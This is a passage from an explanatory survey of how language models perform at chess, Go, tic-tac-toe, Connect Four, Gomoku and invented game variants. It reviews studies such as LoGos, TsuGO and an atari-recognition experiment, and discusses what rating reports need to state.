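A rating from engine games is probably a fair guide to a model's first game against a stranger, but a much weaker one to a long match against someone who has read the model's earlier games. Neither Bhaskar and colleagues nor ChessBenchLLM tested either situation, because all the opponents they used were programs.

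### What a usable rating includes

A reader can compare a rating with others only if the report states:

- the exact model, its effort setting and the date
- the scale, with the rating of each anchor and where that rating comes from
- the number of games against each opponent, with wins, draws and losses
- everything the prompt contains, including whether it lists the legal moves
- the rules for illegal moves, unreadable replies and timeouts
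- how many games ended for each of those reasons

A reader can use the counts in the last item to recalculate the rating without forfeits. The highest rating in the comparison is 2201 ± 175 on the Lichess scale, for Gemini 3.1 Pro at high effort in October 2026. It is based on 32 games against eight engines rated 1978 to 2865, in which the model received current and earlier FENs but no list of legal moves. The published details don't include the rule for illegal moves or the number of forfeits.

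## Go and other board games

Nearly all the results so far come from chess, which has an unusually large amount of text online. Go has a bigger board and much less written explanation, tic-tac-toe and Connect Four have far simpler rules, and a newly invented game has no text at all. Comparing performance across these games helps separate what a model has learned about chess from what it can work out on its own.

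### Go as text

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid, normally 19 by 19, and try to control more of the board. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A group with no liberties is captured and removed from the board. A move that leaves an enemy group with only one liberty is called an atari, and it threatens to capture that group on the next turn.

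Players name a point by its column letter, from A to T without I, and its row number, counted from the bottom. Smart Game Format (SGF), the usual format for game records, instead gives the colour and two lowercase letters, with the rows counted from the top, so Q16 becomes `pd`. Here is the start of an invented game:

`;B[do];W[dp];B[cp];W[pd];B[ep];W[pp];B[dq]`

Black has played D5, C4, E4 and D3, and White has played D4, Q16 and Q4. The four black stones fill every liberty of the white stone on D4, so Black's last move captures it. The record doesn't include the capture, so a reader has to work out that D4 is empty again and that, under most rules, White still can't play there because the new stone would have no liberties.

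A chess move changes at most four squares, but a capture in Go can clear a large area at once. Othello-GPT could tell which squares were occupied just by copying forward the squares that players had used, a shortcut that fails in Go after the first capture. The ko rule forbids a player from recapturing immediately if that would restore the previous position, because otherwise two players could sometimes take turns capturing a single stone forever. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on earlier moves, and a drawing of the board doesn't show which point is forbidden.

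*Mixing Expert Knowledge* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts a typical game of Go at about 150 moves with 250 legal choices each, compared with 80 moves and 35 choices in chess. Many beginners start on a 9 by 9 board, which has 81 points instead of the full board's 361. Games there are shorter and involve fewer groups, so a model's result on the small board is weak evidence of how well it plays on the full one.

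Illegal-move rates are hard to compare between Go and chess. In a Go position with 250 legal moves, a random point on the 19×19 board is legal about 69% of the time, while a random pair of squares in chess is a legal move less than 1% of the time. Mostly legal play in Go is therefore much weaker evidence that a model is following the game than mostly legal play in chess.

### Early attempts and a small tournament

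Ciolino, Kalin and Noever, who fine-tuned GPT-2 on chess records in 2020, did the same that year with 56,638 Go games in SGF format (*The Go Transformer*). The model could write only 1,024 tokens at a time, or about 170 moves, and most of its coherent openings lasted 30 to 50 moves. It alternated colours correctly and tended to play in the corners, where stones surround territory most efficiently. The paper reports that the model didn't reuse occupied points, but gives no count, and the model never played an opponent. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-2 could produce text that looked like a Go record, but doesn't establish that it could play Go.

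Zommers's later *LLM Go Tournament* tested four general-purpose models against each other and two Go programs. Each model was allowed up to three illegal moves per game before it forfeited. The programs were KataGo, a leading open-source Go engine, and Wally, which dates from 1981 and has about 400 lines of code and seven patterns. GPT-4o lost all ten games against each, by an estimated 61 points to Wally and 178 to KataGo. Zommers doesn't state the board size, but a 178-point margin is possible only on the full board.

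Illegal moves distorted the games between language models. In three of the five pairings with results, the model that won more games was behind on the board by Zommers' estimate. For example, o4-mini beat Grok 4 Fast 3–2 despite being behind by an estimated 61 points. Zommers puts even the strongest model below 500 Elo, among the weakest 5% of players. That figure is a rough judgement, but the losses to Wally make it plausible for GPT-4o.

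Google announced in August 2025 that Go would come to Kaggle Game Arena, but no public Go leaderboard seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

### LoGos

Ma and colleagues trained LoGos, a general-purpose model, to play Go on the full board. They started from versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 and 32 billion parameters.

1. KataGo analysed more than 10 million positions from games by strong players, listing the ten most promising moves in each with likely continuations and winning chances.
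2. A program turned each analysis into text that names the side to move, tries several moves, compares the results and chooses one.
3. The models learned from this text, from 100,000 pieces of human commentary, and from worked examples in mathematics and programming.
4. Reinforcement learning then rewarded them for moves near the top of KataGo's list and for accurate estimates of the winning chance.

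The main test has 1,000 positions, and a move counts as correct if it is among KataGo's candidates. As Go players improve, they count down through the kyu ranks to 1 kyu, then up through the dan ranks from 1 dan. The KataGo-HumanSL networks imitate people of each rank.

| Player | Correct moves |
|---|---|
| LoGos, 32 billion parameters | 88.6% |
| LoGos, 7 billion parameters | 88.1% |
| KataGo-HumanSL, 9 dan (top amateur or professional) | 87.8% |
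| KataGo-HumanSL, 1 dan | 79.7% |
| KataGo-HumanSL, 18 kyu (beginner) | 67.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.3% |
| o1-mini | 27.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters, before training | 1.5% |

Ma and colleagues conclude that LoGos plays at a professional level, but their test only partly supports this. It accepts moves well below the best, which is why a simulated beginner scores 67%, and training rewarded LoGos for almost the same thing the test measures. One bad move can also lose a game while barely changing the average score. Against Golaxy-GiantElephant, a program of about mid-level professional strength, LoGos led for 160 moves, then lost within the next 40. One of its mistakes was answering a local threat when a more valuable move was available elsewhere.

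Part of the problem was that LoGos received only a list of moves, and its accuracy fell as the list grew longer. When Ma and colleagues added the current board as a 19 by 19 table of numbers and repeated the training, accuracy stayed high even after 200 moves. They don't report how often either version made illegal moves.

The experiments also agree with Hwang and colleagues' finding in chess that reinforcement learning can't replace missing knowledge. Models that went straight to reinforcement learning never reached the beginner's 67%. The form of the knowledge also mattered, as a version trained to name KataGo's move without any analysis stayed below 50% after reinforcement learning.

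*Empowering LLMs in Decision Games through Algorithmic Data Synthesis* (2025) treated full games as too resource-intensive to teach and instead trained a model on parts of the task. The model predicted the board after a move almost perfectly, so a language model can learn how captures work. Whether it could keep this up for a whole game remains untested.

### Liberties and life-and-death problems

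In a life-and-death problem, or tsumego, the player must find the move that saves or captures a group of stones. It resembles a chess puzzle, and the fighting takes place in a small part of the board. *TsuGO* (Bai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 600 selected problems with verified solutions, both with four moves to choose from and with no options.

| Player | Easy: options / none | Medium: options / none | Hard: options / none |
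|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80% / 65% | 40% / 21% | 33% / 19% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 52% / 28% | 28% / 11% | 34% / 4% |
| GLM-4.6V | 31% / 2% | 23% / 1% | 29% / 2% |
| KataGo, 200 positions searched | 97% / 49% | 75% / 46% | 58% / 43% |
| Search without a neural network | 33% / 5% | 32% / 1% | 22% / 1% |

A random choice among the four options would succeed about 27% of the time, because some problems have more than one correct move. On hard problems, none of the language models in the table did much better. The easy problems suit beginners ranked 15 to 11 kyu, and Gemini 3.1 Pro missed a third of them when it had to find the move itself.

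Bai and colleagues conclude that even frontier models are far behind KataGo, but Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more of the easy problems than KataGo did (65% to 49%) when the problems came without answer options. Gemini probably didn't read the fights better than KataGo, which tries to win the whole game and so may prefer a move elsewhere on the board. When KataGo could choose only from the four options, it solved 97% of the easy problems.

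Models often analyzed the wrong moves at length. On easy problems without answer options, Kimi K2.5 wrote about 31,000 tokens and examined about six first moves per problem, but 82% of its analysis followed wrong first moves. Models also lost track of liberties, captures and coordinates partway through a line. Kimi scored 35% on these problems when given the position as both coordinates and a grid, compared with 29% with coordinates alone and 20% with the grid alone.

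Even LoGos has trouble with liberties. Chen, Deng and Paullada (2026), in *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente*, fine-tuned the smaller version to label moves and estimate winning chances, then tested it on 1,000 pairs of positions that differed in the location of one stone. A certain move was an atari in one position of each pair, but in the other the threatened group had an extra liberty, and the same move's average winning chance was 5% instead of 48%.

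The model labelled both positions correctly in 14.6% of pairs, fewer than the 25% expected from coin flips. In 58.1% of pairs, it called the move an atari both times. It did worse with larger groups, recognising 69.8% of real ataris against two stones and 58.0% against five or more. These results suggest that the model recognised shapes that usually go with an atari but didn't reliably count the liberties. The extra fine-tuning may have caused some of the errors, and Chen and colleagues tested no other model. Still, their result fits the evidence from chess that a network can choose good moves using local rules that sometimes fail.

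### Tic-tac-toe and Connect Four

A program can examine every continuation in tic-tac-toe and determine the result with perfect play. In this position, O is to move:

```
O . X
. X .
. . .
```

X threatens to complete a diagonal in the bottom-left corner. If O plays there, the game is a draw with correct play. If O plays any of the other five empty squares, X wins at once. Scoring a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1 for the player who moves, the cost of a move is:

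`error = value before the move − value after it`

Blocking the diagonal gives an error of 0, and missing the threat gives an error of 0 − (−1) = 1. This error is exact in a solved game, whereas in chess it depends on Stockfish's estimate and how long it searches. Even an exact error may not reflect differences in quality, because a quick win and a slow one have the same value.

Connect Four, in which players drop pieces into seven columns and try to line up four, is also solved, and the first player wins with perfect play. Ramp Labs' *Which Language Model Masters Connect Four?* reports a small tournament with two games per pairing, in which GPT-5 at high effort won all 14 of its games against seven models, including o3, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the two models in each pairing took turns moving first, GPT-5 won seven games as the second player, and each opponent must have given up a winning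 position.

In March 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro took the lead on Kaggle's Four in a Row leaderboard with 676 points, nearly 200 more than the previous leader, according to Doroshenko. A gap of that size gives Gemini an expected score of about 75% against that model. The gap doesn't measure how close either model is to perfect play, but a solver could measure that directly from the game records.

Models still differed in strength even at tic-tac-toe in 2026. GameTheAI's *February 2026 Leaderboard* (2026), from a hobby site, rated Claude Opus 4.5 at 1404 in the game and fifth-placed GLM-4.7 at 1199. If those ratings are accurate, GLM-4.7 would score about 24% of the points against Claude and lose at least half the games, although a careful player can always draw. In March, GameTheAI reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had played the centre column of a Connect Four board six times in a row. Six legal moves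 would have filled the column with Claude's pieces, but the fourth would already have won the game, so at least one of the six must have been illegal.

*SPIN-Bench* (2025) compared illegal moves across games. In each game, a model lost if it attempted ten illegal moves in a single turn. No model lost at tic-tac-toe this way, but illegal moves were more common in Connect Four and more common still in chess. The paper attributes this to the games' greater complexity. Chance also contributes, because a column picked at random in Connect Four is usually legal for much of the game.

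### Gomoku and larger boards

Topsakal's 2024 competition included gomoku along with the two smaller games. Its rules are almost as simple as those of tic-tac-toe: players place stones on a large grid, and the first to line up five wins. Stones never move or leave the board, so every point in the move record stays occupied. *LLM-Gomoku* (2025) reports that models still often chose occupied points. Asking again or listing the forbidden points helped early in the game, but as the board filled up, the models sometimes kept proposing illegal moves until the program crashed.

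The eventual fix was a program that takes each point the model suggests, finds the legal points on and around it, and has the model score them. This guarantees a legal move, but it can replace the intended move with an adjacent one that may be much worse. The failures show that a large board can cause trouble even in a game without captures, where tracking the position only requires remembering which points have been used.

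### Which explanation of chess skill fits best

If models played chess well mainly because they were trained on so much writing about it, they should do much worse at a similar game that nobody has written about. In *LLMs Suck at Deep Thinking Part 3*, Taylor Gordon Lunt tested this with chess, 9 by 9 Go, Connect Four and an invented variant of each. The six players were four OpenAI models, a random mover and a group of five people. Each pair of players met once in each game, for a total of 90 matches. The prompt explained the rules and listed the legal moves.

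GPT-5 scored 13 out of 15 in the familiar games and 14 out of 15 in the invented ones. Against the people and the random mover, the four models together scored 10 out of 24 in the familiar games and 12.5 out of 24 in the invented ones. The models evidently got no large advantage from text about the familiar games. But the people were beginners at chess and Go and had never seen the variants, so the comparison covers only a low level of play, and the result of a single game depends a lot on chance. People beat GPT-5 at chess and 9 by 9 Go but lost to it at Connect Four and its variant. Lunt concludes that GPT-5 could calculate a few moves ahead but lacked the deeper ideas that larger games require.

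The table compares the games. The amounts of text are rough judgements, since developers don't publish how much material on each game their training data contains.

| Game | What one move changes | Text online | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | fills one square | some | no forfeits in *SPIN-Bench*, but avoidable losses |
| Connect Four | fills one square | some | GPT-5 at high effort won all 14 games against seven other models |
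| Gomoku | fills one point | little | occupied points chosen as the board fills |
| Chess | two to four squares | very much | up to about 2,200 on the Lichess scale |
| Go, 19 by 19 | fills one point and may clear many | many records, few explanations | Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 65% of easy problems |
| Invented variants | depends on the game | none | about as good as at the originals |

Calculation seems to be enough for the small games, where looking a few moves ahead covers most of what matters, but it doesn't explain why models play chess better than Go. Gemini 3.1 Pro plays chess at the level of a strong club player, yet it missed a third of the Go problems meant for near-beginners. Newer models also play chess well. In November 2026, ChessBenchLLM rated Claude Fable 5.2 at 1867 and GPT-6 Astra at 1864, based on 11 and 14 games respectively. Published tests of these models at Go would show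 whether the gap is closing.

Go is harder to follow from text than chess and has less written explanation, and either could cause the gap between the two games. LoGos suggests that missing knowledge is the larger cause. After training on Go, the same kind of model went from 1.5% to 88.6% with only a list of moves as input, and adding a table of the board helped mainly in long games. This suggests that strong chess play comes mainly from knowledge of the game. Written calculation seems to add to that knowledge, and to account for most of the play in small or unfamiliar games.

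A cleaner test would have one model play Gomoku and Go on a 19 by 19 board, with the same notation and reasoning budget and no list of legal moves. If the model tracked the board accurately in Gomoku but not in Go, the likely reason would be captures, which Gomoku doesn't have.
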